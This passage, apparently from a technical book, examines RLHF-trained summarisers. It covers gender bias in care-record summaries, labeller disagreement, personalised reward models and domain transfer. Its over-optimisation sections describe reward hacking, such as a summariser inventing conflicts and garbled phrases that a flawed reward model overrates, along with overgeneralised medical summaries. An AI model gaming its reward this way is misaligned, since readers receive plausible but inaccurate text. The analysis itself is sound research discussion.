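Care records are a different test of the premise, because the person most affected by a summary may never read it. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used descriptions of older people's needs that social workers in a London local authority wrote between 2010 and 2020. Llama 3 made a second version of each description, changing only the person's gender ("Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith"). Rickman excluded cases where gender mattered, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence, which left 617 matched pairs.

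Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings. Two were from 2024 (Llama 3 and Google's Gemma) and two from 2019 (BART and T5). Rickman compared the summaries' sentiment and word counts. Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women, BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma showed the most. The table gives some of Gemma's word counts, based on 3,702 summaries for each gender.

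| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The overall difference in physical-health terms is under 5%, but individual summaries could differ a great deal. In one pair, Gemma described Mr Smith as an 84-year-old man living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but described Mrs Smith as independent "despite her limitations" and able to maintain her personal care. In another, Gemma wrote that the hospital had treated Mr Smith for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that Mrs Smith had "subsequent health complications". The word "text" is more common in summaries about women because Gemma more often began them by describing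 the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") instead of the person.

Checking for invented facts would miss most of this. Rickman searched all the summaries from the four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a diagnosis that wasn't in the record. The problem was mainly what Gemma left out or described vaguely. "Health complications" is a true description of delirium and a chest infection, but a care manager who reads only the summary might think that Mrs Smith needs less help than Mr Smith.

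A careful labeller would be unlikely to notice the pattern. Someone who compares two summaries of Mrs Smith's record might reasonably prefer either, and can't see what the model would have written about Mr Smith. Fairness here is a property of the summariser across many records, which one can write as

```
p(y | record about Mrs Smith) = p(y′ | same record about Mr Smith)
```

where y′ is summary y with the gendered words changed. Preference labels compare summaries of the same text, so no label directly compares a summary about a woman with one about a man. A labeller who always preferred explicit descriptions of need might happen to correct the bias, but labellers could also agree on every comparison and leave it in place.

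The study doesn't show that preference labels caused the difference. Rickman compared finished models that differ in many ways, and BART and T5, which learned without preference labels, showed some bias. The study also didn't test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. Rickman argues that they could, because managers use such records to decide how urgently people need help, although a face-to-face assessment should correct some false impressions. The records were under 500 words and came from one authority, and the models are now two years old. Llama 3's result suggests that a summariser can avoid the bias, but not that developers would discover the bias from their preference labels.

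### Labellers from the affected groups

OpenAI's remedy for contested tasks was to involve the people affected. For care records, these would include the managers who read the summaries and the older people whose care depends on them. They might notice differences that other labellers wouldn't, such as between "requires assistance" and "unable to meet his needs at home".

The groups may also want different things. In Gemma's summaries, Mr Smith was "a disabled individual" and Mrs Smith was "a wheelchair user". Some people who use wheelchairs might prefer the second description because it is more specific, while a manager deciding on funding might find the first more useful. They could all agree that the summariser should treat men and women alike but disagree about which description to use for both.

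Adding a few affected people to a large pool of labellers would change little. If they supply 10% of the labels and everyone else prefers the opposite summary, the odds against the summary they prefer are 9^20 to 1 at β = 0.05. Screening could remove them altogether, because a developer who keeps only labellers who agree with the researchers will tend to dismiss the people hired for their different point of view.

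Confidentiality is another obstacle. Rickman had to process the care records in a secure environment with limited computing power and couldn't publish them, so a developer could hardly send such records to dozens of labellers. Invented records might be a substitute. Rickman also had language models write about 400 records, and the results were consistent with those from the real records.

Affected people may therefore have more influence if they help to write the standard than if they only add labels. They could, for instance, require summaries to name every current diagnosis. They could also compare matched summaries of Mr and Mrs Smith before a care service uses the model. OpenAI's recommendation covers both roles.

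### Keeping disagreement in the data

Another proposal is to stop treating disagreement as a defect. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labellers with poorer agreement rates didn't improve the reward model, and that including low-confidence labels was better than dropping them. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested this more directly in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They took the comparisons in the 2020 data that had several labels and built four training sets of 2,000: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, a balanced mixture, and a random sample.

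They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. Accuracy was highest with the balanced mixture and clearly lowest with the low-agreement set. They also compared each reward model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
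|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Balanced mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a range of agreement is better than the highest possible agreement. The mixture did best on coherence and relevance, but its correlation with factual consistency was less than half that of the high-agreement set. A developer who cares most about faithfulness might therefore choose differently. The random sample had a similar range of agreement to the mixture, but its correlation with factual consistency was almost twice as high. Some of these differences may come from which 2,000 comparisons happened to be in each set.

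The proposal also relies on Gooding and Mansoor's explanation that labellers disagree when two summaries are close in quality. In one of their examples, 22 labellers split evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip, both of which ask whether the writer should revisit childhood places or see new ones. In another, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man. On this view, close comparisons are useful because they teach the reward model finer distinctions.

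That may well explain most disagreement about Reddit posts, but it doesn't help a minority with different tastes. If 30% of readers want short summaries, keeping their labels in the data still produces a single reward model that scores long summaries slightly higher. Training the summariser then magnifies that difference. The minority's labels make the difference smaller, but the minority still doesn't get a summary it would choose.

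### Separate reward models

The more radical option is to give each reader, or each group of readers, a separate reward model. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a procedure for groups and applies it to the 2020 labels:

1. Choose a number of groups and train one reward model for each.
2. Assign each labeller to the group whose reward model best predicts that labeller's choices.
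3. Train a separate summariser against each group's reward model.

The groups come from the labellers' choices, so nobody has to decide in advance whether age, nationality or something else matters. But a group might consist of people who like short summaries or people who were careless in the same way, and the developer has to look at the choices to find out which.

Other studies model individual labellers. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) trains personal reward models for the five labellers who made the most comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) treats each labeller as a separate user and starts each user's model from a shared one. It also includes a synthetic test in which two groups have 15 users each and two have only 5, and notes that such an imbalance biases the shared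 model towards the majority. Personalisation can therefore start from the majority preferences it is meant to correct.

Training a separate reward model for each group lowers accuracy because each model has less data. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of comparisons, from 8,000 to 64,000, raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Splitting 64,000 comparisons equally among eight groups would halve the data three times, so each group's model would lose about 3.3 points. A group that supplied 30% of the labels would lose about 1.9 points. A separate model is worthwhile only if it gains more than this by fitting the group's tastes better. Groups can reduce the loss by sharing most of a model and training only the parts that differ, but predictions for a new reader with no recorded choices must still be based on other people's tastes.

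There is also little evidence about how much real readers would gain. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* uses the 2020 posts and summaries with seven "majority" and three "minority" labellers, but it simulates their conflicting preferences. The simulation can show that a method recovers differences in taste when they exist, but not that the labellers had them. Even the labellers' real choices are a poor guide, because the researchers had trained them to apply a single standard and dismissed some of those who didn't. Untrained readers may differ much more.

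Personalisation is most attractive when a summary affects only its reader. Someone who likes short summaries of Reddit posts can have them without harming anyone else. A care manager who likes brisk, optimistic summaries shouldn't get them if they hide Mrs Smith's chest infection, because Mrs Smith would suffer for the manager's preference. A reward model fitted perfectly to the manager's choices would make this problem worse.

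## Training too hard on predicted preference

No reward model predicts its labellers' choices perfectly. It learns from a limited set of comparisons, and during training it has to score summaries that no labeller has seen. Its score therefore has two parts:

```
score = what labellers would prefer + the reward model's error
```

A summary can score highly either because labellers would like it or because the reward model overrates it. Training makes high-scoring summaries more common, so the harder the summariser is trained to raise its score, the more overrated its summaries are likely to be. This can happen even if the reward model's errors are small and mostly cancel out over a random set of summaries.

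Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the errors are random noise unrelated to quality. If preference and error both follow a bell curve, then

```
expected lead in preference = lead in score × V_preference / (V_preference + V_error)
```

where each V is a variance, a measure of how much that part differs between summaries. If the two variances are equal, a summary that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. Harder training would then deliver half the improvement that the score promised, but it wouldn't make the summaries worse.

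Summaries get worse when the reward model's errors grow as the summariser's output becomes less like the text that labellers compared. If labellers nearly always preferred the longer summary in the training comparisons, the reward model may give longer summaries higher scores without limit. A summariser trained on those scores will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Training past the point where the score stops tracking human judgement is called over-optimisation.

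### The 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise summarisers against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained several summarisers against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying β, the size of the KL penalty. The average log-ratio between the trained and starting models was 3.8 with β at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07 and 19.0 at 0.05. The largest for any summariser was about 250.

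Labellers then compared the results with the human-written reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers' preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's prediction, and eventually they liked higher-scoring summaries less. OpenAI reported that the best summaries had about the same predicted score as the 99th percentile of reference summaries.

In one of the posts, a 28-year-old man who snowboards, surfs and does flips off bridges asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. His own summary gives his age, sex and city and says he would like to learn. The over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It then claims that the delay is harming his fitness "both personally and academically", and ends with a sweary plea to change this "policy".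 The man never mentions logistics or any harm, and the summary leaves out his question about being too old.

The same summariser used nearly the same words for posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a worker who watches Netflix all day. In these summaries, somebody is "stubbornly" doing something despite a "reasonable compromise offer", this is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the writer wants help. Most of the training posts were about relationships, and a good summary of such a post often mentions a conflict, an attempt to solve it, its consequences and a request for advice. The reward model may have learned to reward these elements, and the summariser may have learned to include them whether or not they were in the post. This is a guess, but it would explain why the summary of a post about gymnastics added a conflict. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries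 still give the rough gist of the posts.

Huang and colleagues encountered the problem by accident when they rebuilt the procedure. Two of their training runs with a 1-billion-parameter model ended with average log-ratios of about 50 and 85. Both earned a higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. Some summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. The reward models of this size were poor to begin with, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, compared with 73% and 77% for those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

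### Faults in the reward models

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their final reward models directly for faults, using pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be clearly better. The table shows how often each model scored that summary higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's title | Another post's title | 97.4% | 98.5% |
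| First three sentences | The same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Reference summary | Reference summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| The post's title | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |

The "What should I do?" test used only posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. On most of the other forums, the question would often have belonged in the summary, so the smaller model had probably learned a rule that works for typical posts. The larger model did much better on this test but much worse on the repeated-title test, so a bigger reward model can have faults that a smaller one lacks.

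Both models also favoured length more than the labellers did. In a test on summaries that labellers had edited to improve, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time when the edit made the summary shorter, compared with 76.4% for people. The study's appendix gives these figures as 66.0% and 76.2%, and reports 89.2% for the reward model and 88.6% for people when the edit made the summary longer. By the appendix figures, people preferred lengthening edits about 12 points more often than shortening ones, perhaps because the lengthening edits were better. For the reward model the difference was 23 points.

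Overall accuracy hides these faults. On pairs of summaries from the larger supervised summariser, the larger reward model agreed with a labeller 69.7% of the time, almost as often as two labellers agreed with each other (70.8%). But a summariser produces a million drafts during training, and if a few exploit a fault, training makes that kind of draft more common.

### Picking the best of N

Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward model. The summariser writes N summaries of a post without any further training, and the one with the highest score is kept. This method can also over-optimise, and a simple formula gives its distance from the starting model.

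Suppose we rank everything the starting model might write about a post by its score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of N drafts falls at position u with a density of N·u^(N−1), so it is N times as likely as a single draft to be at the very top. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected drafts gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

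```
KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

N = 64:   log 64 − 63/64  =  4.16 − 0.98  ≈  3.2
```

Selecting the best of eight drafts gives a distance of 1.2, and selecting the best of 512 gives 5.2. The formula assumes that no two drafts tie. If the starting model always wrote the same summary, picking the best of 64 would change nothing, so the real distance would be zero. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) therefore treats the formula as an upper bound.

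By this measure, best-of-N selection stays close to the original model. It would need about 180 million drafts per post to move as far as the final 1.3-billion-parameter summariser, whose average log-ratio was 18.0. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged summaries with the same average score about equally good whichever method had produced them, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further. The extra distance therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning optimised the score that much harder. Some of its changes add to the distance by altering the model's probabilities without affecting the score. A distance found to be safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for the other.

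The researchers also used best-of-N selection to compare their reward models with the usual alternative, ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts words shared with a reference summary. The quality of summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level, so the reward models were a much better target despite their imperfections.

### Curves from a simulated labeller

Finding the point where human preference peaks takes many labels, because the differences are small and researchers must measure them repeatedly. Gao and colleagues avoided collecting so many by simulating the labeller with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally,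 they optimised against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell, as human preference had in 2020. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

```
best-of-N:                gold score = d · (α − β·d)
reinforcement learning:   gold score = d · (α − β·log d)
```

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. (This β is unrelated to the size of the KL penalty.) The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 at a KL of 6.25, and the whole gain is gone at a KL of 25. Halving β to 0.1 moves the peak to a KL of 25 and doubles the peak gold score.

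Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results for values up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning doesn't hold very near the starting point. The main limitation is the simulated labeller, which isn't affected by fatigue and always gives the same answer to the same question. It is also a reward model, so it and the proxies may share weaknesses that people don't have.

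Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for DPO and related methods. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well when GPT-4's choices replaced the gold score. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length is only one of the features that such training can exploit.

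### Stopping earlier

The KL penalty is the standard safeguard, but Gao and colleagues found that in the simulation it had much the same effect as ending training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, regardless of the penalty's strength, and a stronger penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

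A developer therefore still has to decide when to stop training. The reward model's score can't guide that decision because it keeps rising after summary quality peaks, so people have to judge summaries from several stages of training. Stopping too early also has a drawback. *PIRA* (2025), which proposes a different way to build reward models, argues that limits on distance often leave some of the model's potential unused.

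### Collecting fresh labels

Another remedy is to pause training, have labellers compare the summariser's latest outputs, and train a new reward model on data that includes these comparisons. The new labels cover kinds of summary that were missing from the old reward model's training data. If the summariser has started writing about stubborn people and compromise offers, labellers can reject those summaries, and the new reward model will score them lower.

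Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, then

```
gold score = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)
```

When α is 1, β is 0.2 and d is 4, one stage gives a gold score of 2.9 and four stages give 4.0. The formula assumes that α and β stay constant across stages and that the distances can be summed. It can't hold for unlimited k. Random noise also lowers α, and fresh labels don't recover what the summariser loses to this noise.

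The 2020 project worked in a similar way. According to the appendix, the final reward models learned from about 17,600 comparisons that the earlier version lacked. Some 15,000 of these included a summary either selected using an earlier reward model or written by a summariser trained against one. The final 1.3-billion-parameter summariser moved almost as far from its starting point as one trained against the earlier version (18.0 against 19.0), and labellers still preferred its summaries to the reference summaries. Better training settings and cleaner data also helped, so the new labels don't fully explain this result.

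Reliable new labels get harder to collect as the summaries improve. Two labellers agreed on 71% of comparisons between summaries from the larger supervised summariser, but on only 60% (plus or minus 6 points) when both summaries came from the larger summariser trained on preference labels, so new labels tend to be noisier than older ones.

### Larger reward models and more labels

In the simulation, larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise further against them before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Enlarging the model that writes the responses didn't make over-optimisation worse. In the 2020 study, doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for doubling the number of labels.

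How much more labelling can achieve is the subject of a newer study. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that a given number of comparisons can support:

```
possible gain ≈ constant × √( min(log M, K) )
```

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. When K is small, the model can't move far enough to use all the information in the labels. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. The limit is logarithmic because training resembles picking the best item from a large random sample. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above it.

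To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated labeller and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

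If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 60,000 comparisons to 120,000 would raise it by about 3%, and going to 600,000 by about 10%. Buying ten times as many labels of the same kind is an expensive way to get a 10% increase. But these results come from simulated labels, and from selecting or reweighting finished responses rather than training a model. Aouad and colleagues call for tests with human preferences.

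### Using several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to do this: take the average, take the lowest score, or lower the score when the models disagree. A summary that exploits a fault in one model will then score highly only if the others overrate it too.

The benefit depends on how far the models make the same mistakes. If m reward models each have errors with variance v, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

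```
v · [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/m ]
```

Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors removes 80% of the error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only 40%, and adding more models can never remove more than half.

Reward models trained on the same labels are likely to share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that ensembles hold up better when their members differ from the first stage of training, on general text, than when they differ only in the final stage, on preference labels. Even these ensembles don't eliminate the problem, because all their members share some failures. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that ensembles lack information about responses unlike those in the training data. An ensemble may therefore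 work best alongside fresh labels, since developers can use disagreement between its members to choose which summaries to send to labellers.

### If the prediction were perfect

All these remedies try to bring the reward model closer to the labellers, or to limit the damage when it departs from them. Suppose they succeeded completely. The score would then match what labellers prefer, which has two parts of its own:

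```
what labellers would prefer = quality for the reader + labellers' shared errors
```

Training would raise both. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments don't capture this second source of over-optimisation, which arises when the labels differ from what people want. In their simulation, the gold model's scores are correct by definition.

The earlier estimates for confident wording show how this could happen even with a reward model that predicts labellers' preferences perfectly. If only about one labeller in seven notices an assertively worded error, that model would give an accurate summary a lead of about 0.3 over an otherwise equal one with the error. Now suppose the summary with the error is also a little longer, and labellers' preference for length is worth 0.4. The summary with the error then leads by 0.1. At the 2020 penalty setting, the ideal summariser would write it about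 seven times as often as the accurate one, if the starting model wrote both equally often.

New labels from the same people wouldn't correct this, because the labellers would overlook the same error. They could see that something was wrong with the gymnastics summary, and their preference for that summariser's output fell. But they would keep preferring a summariser that exploited errors they couldn't see.

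## From one kind of text to another

So far the texts have mostly been Reddit posts like those the labellers read. A summariser in use also has to pick out the main points of other texts, such as news reports and hospital records, and put them into clear sentences. Even if it has the skill to do that, the kind of summary that labellers preferred for a Reddit post may not be right for the new text. For example, it might write a fluent, accurate 40-word summary of a drug trial but leave out the dose, which a doctor would want included.

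### What the 2020 labels covered

All the posts were in English and came from 29 forums that Stiennon and colleagues thought a general reader could follow. A forum about relationships supplied 54% of the posts, a legal advice forum supplied 1.7%, and a forum for asking doctors questions supplied 0.24%, or 283 posts. No post was longer than 512 tokens, and the summaries had to be under 48 tokens.

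These limits affect the model's standard for a good summary as well as its skill at writing one. People who ask for advice about a partner usually describe their own lives in everyday words. Their posts have no sample sizes or margins of error for a summary to omit, and a small mistake in the summary rarely hurts anyone. The researchers acknowledged that the large number of relationship posts raised concerns about how general their models were, but pointed to the results on news articles as reassurance.

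### The news test

In this test, the models summarised articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which were more than twice as long as the Reddit posts. The first stage of their training, on general text, had included news, but the preference labels and reinforcement learning used only Reddit posts. Labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7.

The first two columns of figures in the table are the researchers' results. The last two are estimates of the rating each source would get if its summaries averaged 175 or 314 characters, based on how much its ratings rose with each extra 100 characters. T5 is a Google model, and the others are OpenAI models with 6.7 billion parameters.

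| Source of the summary | Average characters | Rating | Estimate at 175 | Estimate at 314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 | 4.70 | 5.12 |
| Supervised summariser, Reddit | 127 | 4.41 | 4.59 | 5.12 |
| Summariser trained on preference labels, Reddit | 175 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 6.46 |
| Supervised summariser, news | 300 | 5.40 | 4.94 | 5.45 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 5.35 | 5.54 |
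| T5, supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 | 5.50 | 5.91 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 5.21 | 5.68 |

Supervised training on Reddit summaries did not help the model summarise news. It scored slightly below a model that had only seen examples in its prompt. Preference training raised the score by 0.84 points, nearly to that of OpenAI's own news-trained model. OpenAI concluded that its models had "learned something more general about how to summarize text".

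The Reddit summarisers also read less of each article, at most 512 tokens compared with 1,999 for OpenAI's news-trained model. The shorter limit matters little for news articles, which usually put the main facts first, but it would cut off the results section of most scientific papers.

Differences in length make the ranking uncertain. At 314 characters, the summariser trained on preference labels ranks first, but this estimate is a long extrapolation. Its summaries averaged 175 characters with a standard deviation of only 30, so labellers rated hardly any close to 314. At 175 characters, it ranks slightly below the reference summaries and T5, and it is estimated to overtake the reference summaries at about 190. OpenAI reported that it beat the reference summaries after a correction for length, but on these estimates that is true only of its longer summaries, not its typical ones.

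The reference summaries were also easy to beat. Even after a correction for length, they scored lower than the first three sentences of the article (5.54 against 5.68). The researchers reviewed 143 of the labellers' judgements and found 20 in which the three sentences scored at least three points higher than the reference summary. In 13 of these the reference summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. This is probably because the reference summaries were bullet-point highlights from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline.

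In one article, a Dutch firm hires pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The reference summary describes the robots' old car parts and names their creator, but leaves out the firm and the event. It scored 3. OpenAI's news model, trained on such summaries, made the same omission and scored 4. The summariser trained on Reddit preferences mentioned the firm, the robots and the event, and scored 5. The article's first three sentences scored 7. Coming close to the reference summaries, or to a model that imitates them, is therefore a modest achievement.

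### Agreement about news

The reward model gives a more direct test of whether preferences about Reddit posts predict preferences about news. On pairs of summaries from OpenAI's news-trained model, the larger reward model agreed with a labeller 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% (plus or minus 4 points) between two labellers.

Length could explain much of this, because always picking the longer summary would have agreed with a labeller 62.4% of the time, compared with only 57% on Reddit. But the reward model seems to have learned more than to favour longer summaries. It agreed with the majority of three or more labellers on 80% of comparisons, while the longer summary was the majority's choice on only 57.5%. The gap between these two figures is much larger than their margins of error, which are six to eight points.

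Trained judges don't always work this well on unfamiliar text. In Schmidtová and colleagues' study of hotel highlights, most trained measures of faithfulness did worse than simple word overlap, and one correlated at only 0.08 with people's judgements.

The news results are good evidence that the reward model's skill carried over from Reddit posts. It was trained without any labels on news summaries, yet it predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did. The results are weak evidence that the standard for a good summary suited news, because the same researchers set it for both kinds of text. If labellers carried over a preference from Reddit that news readers don't share, the reward model would have learned it too and would agree with them just as often. The researchers themselves thought the Reddit standard needed some adjustment, and told labellers to give less weight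 to how smoothly a news summary read and to whether it matched the article's purpose.

News is also a fairly easy test of the standard, because labellers can understand the articles. In another example, an airline removes a family from a plane after their toddler becomes upset. The smaller summariser wrote that the incident "was later determined to have been justified", while the larger one attributed this opinion to the airline. Labellers gave the smaller model's summary 4 for accuracy and the larger model's 7. They could tell that an airline's view of its own conduct isn't a finding. Recognising which qualifiers matter in a medical abstract takes more knowledge, and mistakes there matter more.

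### Scientific conclusions without their limits

In a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they took other diabetes medicines. The drug had no effect on their body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 reduced this to the claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease. It omitted the dose, the 26-week period, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

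A labeller following the 2020 instructions could reasonably prefer the short version. It is clear and captures the essence of the result, and those two criteria ranked above accuracy. The trial's own conclusion is 43 words long, which would probably exceed the 48-token limit on its own.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected this example while testing ten models. They gathered 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and 600 summaries of 100 full medical articles. They then recorded whether each text's conclusions included any of three kinds of broad claim:

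- a statement about a whole category of people or things, with no quantity attached ("parental warmth is protective")
- a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study
- a recommendation to act

The original abstracts sometimes make such claims too, so the table compares how many originals and how many summaries contain one. It covers 100 medical abstracts. A dash means the researchers didn't test that combination.

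| Text | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them generalise more. But lowering the temperature, a setting for how much chance affects the choice of words, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

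Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the original abstracts, and recommend Claude for summarising science. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model in the study. Its summaries made broad claims roughly twice as often as the originals did. It had only one fewer summary with broad claims than ChatGPT-4.5, which the researchers list among the models that overgeneralise.

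Experts can summarise a trial without this fault. For the 100 full articles, the researchers compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those in NEJM Journal Watch, which experts write for other experts. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries, which is less dramatic than 4.85 times as many summaries:

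```
experts:  20% of summaries   →  odds = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
models:   odds = 4.85 × 0.25 = 1.21   →  1.21 / 2.21 = 55% of summaries
```

The 20% figure is only an illustration. Peters and Chin-Yee add that press-office writers might overgeneralise more than these experts.

Some of the changes they counted are mild. One summary turns the finding that coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats into the claim that it doesn't significantly increase them. The researchers didn't assess whether the broader claims were true, and other trials may support some of them. But someone who asks for a summary of one study can't tell which claims go beyond it.

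Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference labels might cause overgeneralisation, because the people who rate answers may favour confident, widely applicable ones, but their study doesn't show that the labels are the cause. Hosking and colleagues found that assertive answers get higher ratings, which fits this explanation. Peters and Chin-Yee also note that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview release, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This is weak support, because a preview may have had as much preference training as a finished product. Anthropic also trains its models on human preferences, so the effect can't be inevitable. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the counts are a poor guide to current models.

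### Hospital records

Some of the best evidence that models' skill at summarising carries over to other kinds of text also comes from medicine. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, which tell the doctors who take over a patient's care what happened in hospital. In each pair, a physician at a Dutch academic hospital had written one summary and GPT-4o had written the other from the patient's record. Two clinicians, who didn't know which was which, rated both summaries from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness and conciseness. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the physicians' summaries and GPT-4o's.

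Although the total scores were equal, GPT-4o's summaries had a median of 4.5 for completeness and 5 for conciseness, while the physicians' had 5 and 4.5. The two sets are equally good only if a point of conciseness is worth as much as a point of completeness, and the clinicians' answers to another question suggest that it isn't. Both reviewers would have trusted 279 of the physicians' summaries in routine care, but only 249 of the model's. Doctors using the hospital's everyday version of the tool have to review and edit each draft.

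Clinicians may also overlook omissions unless someone points them out. *OmitEHR* (2026) tests a program of the same name that searches patient records for details missing from a summary. Two clinicians reviewed the ten most important omissions it suggested for each of 25 model-written accounts of a hospital stay. For 24 of the 25, both clinicians confirmed at least one suggestion as clinically meaningful. When a language model made the suggestions instead, both confirmed at least one for only 12 accounts, so the number of known omissions depends heavily on how one looks for them.

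The clinicians often disagreed about which omissions mattered. Of the 141 program suggestions that at least one of them considered meaningful, they agreed on only 71. Mehri and colleagues' reviewers agreed closely on total scores, although most of those scores were near the maximum. Doctors can evidently agree that a summary is good but disagree about what it should have included.

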